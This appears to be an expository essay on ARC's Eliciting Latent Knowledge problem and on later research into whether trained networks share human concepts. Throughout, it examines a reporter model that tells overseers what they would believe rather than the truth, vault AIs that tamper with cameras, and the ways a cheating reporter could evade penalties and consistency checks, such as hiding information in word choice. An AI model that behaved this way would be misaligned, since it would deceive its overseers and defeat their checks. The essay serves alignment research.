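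So the builder tries to teach people about transistors. AI assistants could do the science and explain the results to them, and methods such as debate and amplification could keep the assistants honest. Christiano and colleagues assume that all this works perfectly. The operator would then know much more and could set traps that an uninformed observer would miss.

The breaker replies that explanation may take far more computation than prediction, as in the example of protein folding. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and these adjustments need not correspond to anything people would recognise as a hypothesis or an experiment. Christiano and colleagues want a method that requires only slightly more computation than training the vault AI without a reporter, since otherwise developers who skip the reporter will have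 an advantage. Suppose that training the vault AI takes 1 unit of computation, and that training assistants to explain everything it has learned takes 100. A developer limited to 1.1 units can then explain only part of what the AI has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person possible within that limit will match every label but miss tampering that relies on the unexplained part.

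Christiano and colleagues admit they haven't shown that explanation must take so many resources. A builder could defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people can learn whatever gradient descent can learn, using similar resources. They didn't see how anyone would argue for this, but nothing rules it out.

Finally, the builder suggests that people use the efficient search themselves, through a method called imitative generalization. A computer searches possible changes to the human Bayes net and keeps the one that lets people make the best predictions while seeming reasonably plausible to them. People then adopt the improved net, use it to operate the vault, and label the results. Ideally, they would learn about transistors and keep their old concepts of diamonds and robbers.

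But the best net may not contain those concepts. Christiano's essay explains how this could happen, using a model that consists of atoms and a short rule for reading the video off the atoms in a computer's memory. A search of this kind gives each candidate model h roughly the score

log₂ P(h) + log₂ P(data | h)

where the first term measures how plausible the model is in advance, and the second how well it predicts the video. Suppose that it takes 1,000 bits to define "diamond" in terms of atoms. Including the definition lowers the first term by about 1,000 and does nothing for the second, because the model already predicts every pixel. The search will therefore leave it out. It could also return a net that still has a variable called "diamond" but uses it for something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

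People would then have a model that predicts what the camera shows very well but has no variable for the diamond. They could inspect the model, as if aliens had handed us the code of the simulation we live in, and might recognise the true correspondence between its concepts and ours. But the report seeks a procedure that would find this correspondence for any model, and it doesn't have one. If people search for a reporter by checking its answers against their own, they may get the human simulator again.

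The report then turns from the training data to ontology identification and to penalties on how the reporter computes its answers, all of which have counterexamples too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later invited the public to submit proposals. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive all of ARC's existing counterexamples, so that the breaker would need to specify a new one. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader suggested forcing the AI to use an ontology compatible with ours, but ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered this. *ELK prize results* (2022) lists 197 proposals and 32 prizes totalling $274,000. ARC had a further counterexample for each of the main families of winning proposals, so the prizes did not mean that it had found a solution. Most submissions explored ideas it had already considered.

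### What a mismatch might look like

The usual picture of an ontology mismatch comes from physics, as with the AI that represents only atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this kind of mismatch useful for making up examples but don't think it's very likely. They also expect it to be one of the easier kinds to solve, because scientists are good at working out how large things are made of small ones, and a suitable penalty could probably pick out the right translation.

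The AI might instead use higher-level concepts than ours. Eliciting Latent Knowledge imagines a system that forecasts society from the spread of ideas without representing what anyone believes. The system could still predict what a particular person will say, since its forecasts have consequences for individuals. But a reporter trained on it might learn to predict people's answers instead of translating the forecasts into facts about individuals.

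Christiano and colleagues worried by far the most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not look like concepts at all. The AI's general habits of thought might be mixed up with its beliefs about particular things, or it might reason directly from a web of correlations with no levels in it. They found such a mismatch hard to describe, almost by definition, so they pointed to large language models instead. Researchers who looked inside these models in 2021 recognised some of the computations but failed to recognise many others. Christiano and colleagues thought the models might be using human concepts that nobody had yet located, or that some of their computation might have no short explanation. They suspected that people who expected familiar concepts lacked imagination, but they didn't claim to know that those people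 were wrong.

### Which questions the reporter has to answer

Christiano and colleagues require only narrow elicitation, and they use several odd cases to explain which answers count as unambiguous.

Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes influenza, while the AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If miasma is the only way people explain such outbreaks, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern they have in mind. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say that there was no miasma, even though the guests fell ill in the same way. The AI doesn't have to explain viruses. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept a counterexample based on miasma anyway, because the concept is too vague for an answer to be clearly wrong.

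In the ship of Theseus puzzle, people replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the originals remain, and philosophers disagree about whether it is still the same ship. Christiano and colleagues need the AI to distinguish between a ship that looks the same because nothing has happened to it and one that looks the same because someone chose new planks to match the old ones, but they don't need it to resolve the puzzle. In the second case, as with the swapped chair, it would be plainly wrong to say that nothing had happened.

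The required explanation also depends on what people already believe about the cause. If Bob picks 7 when someone asks him for a random number, people attribute the choice to chance, and the AI may do the same even if tiny machines in his brain decided it. But if he says that Paris is the capital of France after a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, the AI would be wrong to say that he answered correctly because he learned it at school.

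Christiano and colleagues think this seemingly low standard may be enough even for an AI that might run much of the world, because people who are safe, healthy and free to think can leave harder questions to their future selves. They also argue that if it's ever debatable whether someone is still alive, something has already gone wrong, so a cautious AI shouldn't need to settle borderline cases. They sketch a procedure in which a person judges only the next day or so. She asks the AI about the possible versions of herself tomorrow and chooses the one she would most trust to take over. That version chooses the next, and so on, until a much wiser successor can judge the AI's long-term plans.

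The weakest point is manipulation too subtle for her to notice. Suppose she watches a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She never saw anything wrong, so narrow elicitation won't flag the manipulation. The report's tentative solution is to compare her with versions of herself who saw other advertisements she would have considered just as acceptable. If nearly all of them think devoting her life to paperclips is a bad idea, the AI should give little weight to the one who doesn't.

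But unusual circumstances aren't always suspicious. Most possible mixtures of gases might slowly drive people mad, so by the same reasoning the AI could conclude that madness is the normal result of careful thought and that ordinary air distorts it. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a preference for conditions like the ones people evolved in. They call the whole approach their best guess and say it needs much more work.

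### How much of the problem this is

Even a full solution to ontology identification would leave part of ELK unsolved. Christiano and colleagues very tentatively divide the difficulty into ontology identification and learned optimization, in which the predictor itself does some learning or planning. For example, once it has inferred which objects are in the vault, it might train a small, fast model of how they collide. Some of its knowledge would then be in the small model, and the reporter would have to solve the whole elicitation problem again to extract it. Christiano and colleagues start with ontology identification because it looks like the simpler case, and one that a solution to learned optimization would build on. They couldn't say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

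Christiano and colleagues attribute two beliefs to people who expect alignment to go well in practice. The first is that ELK is easy even for very capable systems, either because training doesn't produce the human simulator, although it could, or because researchers can read the answers directly from the network. The second is that developers can rely on weaker systems until those have helped to solve the problem. The counterexamples are compatible with both beliefs because they concern only what could happen. Developers who rely on weaker systems still have to recognise when people no longer understand the subtasks that debate and similar methods produce. Christiano and colleagues think their work could help with that even if they never find a worst-case solution.

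Eliciting Latent Knowledge also describes what its authors would do if someone gave them a powerful AI and very little time to prepare. They would train many reporters in different ways and reject any plan if even one reporter detected tampering. A reporter that goes wrong in unfamiliar situations is probably doing something like human simulation, so its mistakes should usually be false reassurances, and even a single report of tampering should be taken seriously. They thought that this approach, together with careful labelling and several of their penalties, might well be enough for ontology identification in practice. For large models that do their own learning and planning, they expected that it would almost certainly fail.

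## Penalties meant to favour honest translation, and their counterexamples

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to every training question, so something other than the answers has to make training choose the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues looked for it in the reporter's size and in the work it does to reach an answer. Their training procedure minimises a sum:

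L(r) = L_QA(r) + λ · R(r)

Here r is a reporter, and L_QA(r) is its loss on the questions, which is zero if every answer is good. R(r) is a penalty, or regularizer, and the positive number λ sets its weight. With perfect labels, L_QA is zero for both reporters, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, however small λ is. If λ is too large, training may instead produce a reporter that says "yes" to everything, which is short and quick but often wrong.

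A penalty that favoured the direct translator would also make labelling errors easier to deal with. Suppose the errors add e to the direct translator's loss and nothing to the human simulator's. Training still favours the direct translator if λ times the amount by which the simulator's penalty exceeds the translator's is greater than e. Developers could also look for the few training examples that make training favour the simulator instead, and check their labels or discard the examples.

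### How long a reporter has to be

The human simulator has to contain a whole human model, including how the concepts relate to one another, even if it only ever answers questions about diamonds. The direct translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each concept. It might therefore be shorter, in which case a penalty on length would select it. (In a neural network, the sum of the squared weights can serve as a rough measure of length.)

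The counterexample is a very large predictor, and some made-up numbers show how it works. Suppose the human model has 10,000 concepts and it takes 1,000 bits to describe how each one relates to the others. Another million bits describe how to do inference and how to read the video. The human simulator is then 11 million bits long, whatever the predictor is like. The direct translator needs a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's variables. Suppose the predictor has N variables and each concept depends on one in every 100,000 of them. It takes log₂ N bits to name one variable out of N, so the direct translator's length is

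10,000 × (N / 100,000) × log₂ N bits

| Variables in the predictor | Variables per concept | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 2 million | 11 million | direct translator |
| 3 million | 30 | 6.5 million | 11 million | direct translator |
| 5 million | 50 | 11.1 million | 11 million | human simulator, just |
| 10 million | 100 | 23 million | 11 million | human simulator |
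| 100 million | 1,000 | 266 million | 11 million | human simulator |

The preference reverses just below 5 million variables, and increasing λ doesn't restore it. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a separate reporter for a single question. The direct translator then needs only one definition, while the human simulator still needs the entire human model. With these numbers, the reversal moves to roughly 30 billion variables. This is a big improvement, but it doesn't help in the worst case, because the predictor could be larger still.

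The length of the direct translator depends much less on how many variables the predictor has than on how many go into each concept. If the predictor had a single variable for each human concept, the direct translator would need only 10,000 × log₂ N bits, which is about 400,000 for a predictor with a trillion variables. A penalty on length would then favour honest translation at any size anyone could build. So if Wentworth is right about natural abstractions, such a penalty could be enough for the concepts his argument covers. The penalty fails when the definitions keep getting longer, as they might if the predictor works in low-level physics and the reporter has to say how many people are in the room. Each layer between the two descriptions (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms, fields) may lengthen the translation. Christiano and colleagues don't find this example very realistic, but they thought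 the networks of 2021 already looked complicated enough inside for translation to be long.

The formula overstates the length of regular definitions because it lists every variable by name. In the vault example, the cells follow a pattern, so τ covers 1,000 of them in a few lines of code. Only irregular definitions have to be long. In the Game of Life example, the direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The rules people use for the same objects, such as "moves diagonally at speed 1", grow more slowly.

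It is too optimistic in another respect. A predictor that forecasts what people do and say must already contain a model of people, and the human simulator could use that model instead of supplying its own. Suppose using it took only 100,000 bits. With one variable per concept and a million variables, the direct translator would need 200,000 bits, so the penalty would favour the human simulator even in what should be an easy case. The penalty would still favour honesty in a reporter for a single question, since one definition would take 20 bits. Christiano and colleagues thought such sharing almost inevitable if developers trained the predictor and reporter together. They left it aside because a method that prevented it would still have to deal with a human simulator that brings its own model. For systems that learn mainly from human writing, though, the shared model may well be the more pressing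 problem.

### How much work it has to do

A penalty on computing time is meant to favour the direct translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to do inference in the human model even to answer one question. This penalty can also fail when the predictor is large. If a predictor has 10 trillion variables and the answer depends on a good share of them, just reading them could take longer than simulating a person.

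But the human simulator's work can also grow. It has to reconstruct what happened from the video and the actions, which may be very hard, while the direct translator reuses the predictor's reconstruction. Reusing it may save more work as predictors become more capable.

The breaker therefore has to assume that the inference problems in the training data are fairly easy for the human simulator. Some real-world problems, such as decrypting a message, are certainly hard, but they don't help the builder, because the predictor probably can't solve them either and the direct translator would have nothing to report. The builder needs cases in which the predictor had to solve a hard problem to predict the video, and the human simulator would have to solve it again from scratch. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out finding a way to generate such cases, and thought this counterexample left much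 more hope than the earlier ones. Even if the reporter that needed the least computation used direct translation as only one step among several, developers might be able to extract that step.

Another penalty relies on the predictor computing the video last. The human simulator needs the video, whereas the direct translator can read the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. So the developers penalize the reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, and also for its own computation. If its own computation were not penalized, the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's calculations itself.

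Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The predictor computes the theft after 300 units of computation and the rip after 1,000. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone after 300 units, but the human simulator needs all 1,000 because its answer depends on whether people will notice.

A more careful thief reverses this advantage. She first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and she will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After 100 units, the predictor has computed that people will go on believing the diamond is safe, but not yet whether she will steal it. A reporter could follow the rule of saying that the diamond is safe as soon as it is clear either that it will be safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter would answer after 100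 units, sooner than the direct translator, and would be wrong if the theft went ahead. In the training data, what people confidently believe is true, so the rule loses no accuracy there, and training may select it if it ever saves time.

### Whether it fits only one predictor

Christiano and colleagues propose penalising a reporter for working with too many predictors. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, the direct translator might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If someone rearranged the predictor's variables, the translator's answers would become meaningless. The human simulator reads only the variables for the actions and the video, so it would work with any predictor that represented those in the same way.

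Counting all possible predictors isn't practical, so the algorithm searches for the simplest alternative predictor with which the reporter's answers still look plausible to people. It then adds the reporter's complexity to any complexity the real predictor has beyond the alternative's. The reasoning is that a good dictionary already contains much of the information in the predictor, so the two together needn't take many more bits than the predictor alone.

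Take the predictor with 10 million variables from the table, for which the direct translator takes 23 million bits and the human simulator 11 million. Suppose first that the predictor is irregular and takes 50 million bits to describe. The simplest alternative might take 40 million bits for the direct translator, but only 5 million for the human simulator. The extra charges are then 10 million and 45 million. Now suppose instead that one short rule governs all the variables, so that the whole predictor takes a million bits:

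| Reporter | Total for the 50-million-bit predictor | Total for the 1-million-bit predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 23 + 10 = 33 million | about 23 million |
| Human simulator | 11 + 45 = 56 million | at most 12 million |
| Human simulator that memorises the predictor | 11 + 50 = 61 million | 11 + 1 = 12 million |

With the irregular predictor, honesty wins, although the penalty on length alone would have chosen the human simulator. The breaker's answer is the reporter in the last row. It stores a description of the predictor it expects, does a random spot check before each answer, and talks nonsense if anything has changed. It works with exactly one predictor, so it avoids the extra charge, but it has to pay for the description. This is expensive if the predictor is irregular and cheap if it is simple. (In the simple case, it hardly needs the trick, because the extra charge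 can't exceed the predictor's own length.)

A predictor that models physics can have a huge number of variables and still be simple, since the same few laws apply to every atom. One objection is that it must also contain a lot of information about starting conditions, including what people are like. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because the human simulator describes people just as well as the direct translator does, but they consider the question open.

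### Whether its answers fit together

So far, the developers have judged each answer separately. They could also run the predictor on many inputs and look for suspicious patterns. For example, tampering might be obvious in one video but leave no visible sign in another, even though the actions are nearly identical. A reporter that describes tampering only in the obvious case may be a human simulator.

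Christiano and colleagues examine a subtler check. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault stops him 1% of the time, and another 1% of the time it tampers with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans have a harmless-looking property X, such as reading the same place in the computer's memory over and over. The predictor has learned that X corrupts the camera, so given X it assigns tampering a 49% chance. People notice X but don't see its significance, so they still assign tampering a 1% chance.

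Given X, the predictor expects a normal-looking video about half the time. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from each of these videos. To a person, tampering and a successful defence are equally good explanations, so across all the cases with X, the simulator reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time. If the two were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time, but it does so only about 0.25% of the time, because either is enough to explain the video. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5%, which is the share among the normal-looking videos only.) The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected if the two were independent. A penalty on the unexplained negative correlation would therefore favour honesty.

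A cheating reporter can try to remove the correlation. It starts with the human simulator's conclusions, searches for pairs of facts that will look suspiciously related, and adjusts its answers in the opposite direction. If it did this well, its answers would look even more consistent than the direct translator's. To choose the direction of the adjustment, it must determine whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe given X. If this required running the predictor many times, cheating would take more computation than translating honestly.

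But a model of intermediate size might reveal the same human errors. Suppose the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. A million runs of the intermediate model would then take about 1/500,000 as much compute as one pass through the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is very far from conclusive. If the developers choose the inputs at random, a reporter answering one question has no information about which others it will be compared with, so its answers must be consistent across an enormous number of combinations. Complexity theorists have found that a checker that questions two provers separately can verify far more than one that questions a single prover. Perhaps some consistency check would make cheating similarly hard, but nobody had found one that clearly did.

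### The contest of 2022

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to submit better proposals. Its rules combined the hard cases into one. The predictor can be arbitrarily large and unfamiliar and still have a very short description. Inference in the human model is easy, and it can become clear what people will believe before it becomes clear what is true. The tampering need not resemble any that people can detect, and may leave no trace that later actions could uncover. A proposal had to work in a case with all these features or show that some of them couldn't occur together. ARC offered $5,000 for such a proposal, or up to $50,000 if the idea was new to ARC and sufficiently promising or needed a new idea to break.

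The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that eight people won a total of $70,000, out of 25 people who submitted 30 proposals. The largest sum, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, none above $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Several submissions contained perspectives, tricks and counterexamples that were new to ARC, but it was surprised by how many people had arrived at the same ideas.

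By far the most popular winning idea was to make the reporter useful to another AI. In a version by Victoria Krakovna with Varma and Kumar, the system has to make its predictions from the reporter's output. A human simulator should do badly at this, because it passes on less of what the system has worked out about the world. The reporter can get around this by hiding information in its choice of words. Developers can block that by allowing only a few answers and checking that they are consistent. ARC replied that the reporter might still hide information in its answers about facts the video doesn't settle. In an extreme case, it could say anything about what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

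Marks proposed that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the answers. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answer is always that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator's answer changes suddenly on the tenth attempt. But a small change is hard to define. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its memory very little but greatly changes the world those sentences describe.

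Another winning idea was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and to penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. In the length table, the direct translator grows from 2 million to 266 million bits as the predictor grows from 1 million to 100 million variables. If this happens in 100 equal steps, each adds about 2.6 million bits, which is less than the 11 million needed to switch to a human simulator. The direct translator could then have the smaller penalty at every step, even though it ends up 24 times as long as the human simulator. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that at some point acquires a second way of predicting the world, as someone who had tracked cells in the Game of Life might start tracking moving objects. The reporter then has to add the whole translation for the new method in one step. If that takes 23 million bits, adding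 a human simulator for the new method incurs a smaller penalty.

Abram Demski suggested using the reporter to experiment on the predictor. The developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the answer "the diamond is there" into "the diamond is gone", rerun the later calculations, and check whether the other answers still make sense. A cheating reporter could treat one part of the predictor's state as instructions. The smallest change would then be to write "pretend that the diamond is gone" there, and the reporter would make up the answers a person would expect if it were.

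Some proposals would compress the predictor's state until it was good for answering questions but not for guessing what people would believe. In the counterexample, the compressor simulates a person and keeps only the conclusions. ARC wasn't sure that such a simulation was computationally feasible, and said that this approach did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder.

ARC both judged the proposals and devised the counterexamples, and it could assume anything the worst case allowed. It awarded prizes partly because some of its counterexamples needed a further pessimistic assumption about the world. This is mildly encouraging about what will work in practice, because a reporter trained with several of these methods would go wrong only if several such assumptions were true at once. But they may well tend to be true together, since a predictor that is very large and unlike us makes many of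 them more plausible.

### The odds Christiano gave in 2021

Christiano put the odds of a worst-case solution at 50% and of major progress within a year at 25%. The 2021 report also expressed optimism that by the end of 2022 its authors would at least be significantly closer either to a solution or to understanding why the problem is hard.

In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's results, Mark Xu, a co-author of the report, put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at "maybe 1/3rd". After about nine months of work, he thought the team had mostly ruled out a simple trick, had met nothing like a core obstruction, and was on track for the weaker outcome. His estimate is lower than Christiano's, but a difference between two people doesn't show that either had become more pessimistic.

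Later in 2022, ARC published a paper on how to reason when quantities are assumed to be unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC called this an open problem central to its approach to ELK. The 2021 report had already named the reasons for a reporter's consistency as probably its most exciting lead, though a vague one. If the move from penalties to a theory of such reasons counts as a qualitative change, then the event Christiano gave a 25% chance could be said to have happened, but that would be a generous reading.

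## How far trained networks share our concepts: the evidence of 2022 to 2026

ARC's worst case allows a predictor to have any concepts at all. Measurement can partly answer whether the networks people actually train have concepts like ours. Since 2022, researchers have compared networks with one another, extracted concepts from a chess program and searched language models for the concepts they use.

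### Do networks agree with each other?

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. You can't compare the embeddings of two networks number by number, because the 38th number in one has nothing to do with the 38th in the other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, instead compared which inputs each network places close together. For each input i they found its k nearest neighbours in the first network, Nᵢ, and in the second, Nᵢ′, and took the average overlap:

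m = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Nᵢ′| / k

The score m is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both networks. The comparison between a vision model and a language model used Wikipedia pictures and their captions, treating each picture and its caption as the same item.

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks with different designs, training goals and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they liken to Plato's ideal reality behind appearances. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark were more like one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, although the agreement score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

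With k = 10 and 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023 ≈ 0.01. A score of 0.16 means that the two models share an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. This is far more than a coincidence, but most of the neighbours still differ. Some of the difference comes from what captions leave out, since longer and more detailed captions raised the score.

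Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world in which every event has its own distinct picture, its own distinct sound and so on. Certain networks that learn which observations occur close together in time will then represent the similarity of two events a and b, up to a constant, as

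K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

where P(a | b) is the probability of observing a near b. If thunder makes up 1% of all observations but 20% of those near a flash of lightning, their similarity is log 20 ≈ 3. A network that learned from sounds and one that learned from pictures would arrive at the same number, because it depends only on the events.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only when an observation preserves all the information about the event. It therefore does not cover the vault, where an undisturbed diamond and a flawless fake produce the same video.

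### Correcting the scores for size

Larger networks can also look more alike than they are, for two reasons identified in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026). First, many similarity measures give even unrelated embeddings a positive score, which grows with the number of embedding dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks provide more chances of a good match.

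They correct the score by shuffling the captions among the pictures and recalculating it many times, repeating the search for the best layers each time. This gives a threshold c that scores from shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time. If the original score s is above c, the corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c). Otherwise it is zero. Suppose a pair of small networks scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a pair of large ones scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.53. The corrected scores are about 0.14 and 0.15, so almost all of the rise in the original score was due to size.

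Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One score, linear centered kernel alignment, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. This is a weaker form of the original hypothesis, and they caution that no similarity score has a natural scale.

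Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that these comparisons change both the scale of the structure and the property being compared at once. It favours "structure over geometry" as the account of what converges. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on what the representations converge to.

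If two networks agree about neighbours, for example by both grouping pictures of diamonds together, you can use the group in one network to find the matching group in the other. But the translation map τ also has to determine where the group ends, and ordinary pictures of diamonds provide little information about that.

### Translation without a dictionary

A stricter test is to find the translation between two networks without any matching pairs to learn from. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for networks that turn passages of text into embeddings. They took a million passages for one network and a different million for the other, and trained a translator called vec2vec in three ways at once:

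1. It maps both kinds of embedding into a common space, and from there into either of the original spaces.
2. Other networks try to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and training adjusts the translator until they can't.
3. Training penalises the translator if an embedding doesn't return to its starting point after a round trip, or if translation changes how similar two passages are.

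This resembles de Blanc's search for a pair of maps with the smallest total error, but it doesn't need a list of states or their transition probabilities.

On text like its training data, vec2vec's translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others in 82–100% of cases, depending on the two networks. In six of the twenty combinations, the embeddings matched about as well without translation. Those six were the pairings among three networks with the same underlying design. In the other fourteen, almost nothing matched without translation.

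The results varied much more on unfamiliar text. Translation from a network called GTR to one called E5 gave the weakest results. In the table, a cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

| Text | Average cosine similarity to the correct embedding | Correct text ranked first | Average rank of the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
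| Tweets | 0.80 | 53% | 13 |
| Patient records | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |

The similarity hardly changes, but the translation almost stops distinguishing one patient's record from another's. It probably still places them all in the right general area, and an average rank of 1,414 out of 8,192 is better than the 4,096 expected by chance. Other combinations did better on the same records, and one reached 60%. But a translation can look good on average and still miss the distinctions someone needs. A map that reliably placed "diamond in the vault" in the right general area could still confuse the diamond with a glass copy.

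To use the method for τ, developers would also need a large sample of embeddings from the human side. Recordings of brain activity come closest, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats them as another partial view of the reality behind images and text. A network trained to imitate human judgment could provide more data, but the translation might then inherit the mistakes of this human simulator.

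### Agreement beyond human data

Nearly all the networks in these studies learned from photographs and text that people had made. Networks that learn from similar data will tend to agree even where the data is wrong, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a network trained on something else would agree with them.

Huh and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that developers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Their argument also applies only to systems that do well at many tasks, because a specialised one may use shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Their own results show some influence from training. Vision models trained on images together with text agreed more with language models, and this agreement fell after further training to classify images.

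If reality causes the convergence, an AI that no longer depends on human data should still share many of our concepts. A more capable system might even share more concepts with other capable systems. But human concepts would also have to be converging toward the same ones, and the studies can't establish this because they test networks on photographs and encyclopedia captions, which don't include situations where a better-informed system would make distinctions that we don't. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict how the world changes after an action, as the predictor in the vault does.

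### What a chess program knew

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games, so it avoids the problem of human data. It became much stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that simple formulas applied to the network's activations could predict many of the quantities that human players and conventional chess programs use, such as the balance of material. This is better evidence for shared concepts than agreement between two networks that learned from the same photographs. But it doesn't show that the network used those quantities to choose its moves, because a formula can recover information that plays no part in the decision.

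Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero that people didn't already have. They illustrated each concept with chess positions and tested whether four top grandmasters could learn it. All four improved at solving such positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't yet have but can understand.

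With only four participants, the study can't estimate how much the average grandmaster would gain or show that everyone can learn from such a program. It also can't test concepts that its method fails to extract, so it shows that some of AlphaZero's extra knowledge can be taught, but not whether the rest can be.

Chess is also unusually favourable to translation. AlphaZero and its opponent have access to the same board, which is completely described by the positions of the pieces and a few facts about earlier moves. They may differ over which positions are promising, but neither can be deceived about where the pieces are. People can also test a new concept by using it in a game and seeing whether they win. The owner of the vault has no such check on a concept that is needed to find out whether the diamond is still there.

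### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of units

The comparisons between networks don't require anyone to say what the concepts are. To list them, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few recognisable parts. For an activation vector x, it calculates

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

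Here W, D, b and c are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction, x̂, and the second penalises using many parts at once. Each number in z measures how strongly one "feature" is present, and the corresponding column of D is that feature's direction in the original network. A dictionary may contain a million features, but only a few are active on any given word. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most and label it accordingly, for example as "diamond".

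Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that sparse autoencoders do not produce a unique and complete list of a network's basic features. Such a list would be the network's ontology, and identifying it would mostly be a matter of labelling. When they moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, they found that the smaller ones' lists were incomplete. They also trained autoencoders on the feature directions of other autoencoders. Features from a larger autoencoder often turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller one, as if "Einstein" consisted of "scientist", "German" and "famous". The larger autoencoder therefore adds information without reaching basic units.

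Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for a different method or choosing the size that suits the task. A researcher who chooses the size partly decides how to divide up the machine's world before translating it. Natural latents have the same difficulty, because they depend on a division of the world into parts.

The result need not prevent us from translating a network's concepts into ours. Human concepts also combine and split, since a bachelor is both unmarried and a man, and we can still translate "bachelor" into French. A translation map has to give the right answers about diamonds, and two quite different dictionaries could both allow that. But the result weakens the hope that developers could check a translation by confirming that it uses the network's single correct feature for diamond.

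### Concepts a language model can put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from the words a model might say. They worked at Anthropic, mostly with its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later on, and averaged the effects over a thousand samples of text:

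J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

J, combined with the model's own rule for turning its final layer into words, gives each word in the vocabulary a direction. Activity in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point, although it may never do so in a given text. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. They treat an activation as verbalizable to the extent that a few of these directions, typically up to 25, can reproduce it.

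The model uses these directions in its reasoning as well as in producing its output. In one example, it completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears nowhere in the text, but the lens finds it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with an "ant" component, the answer changed to 6.

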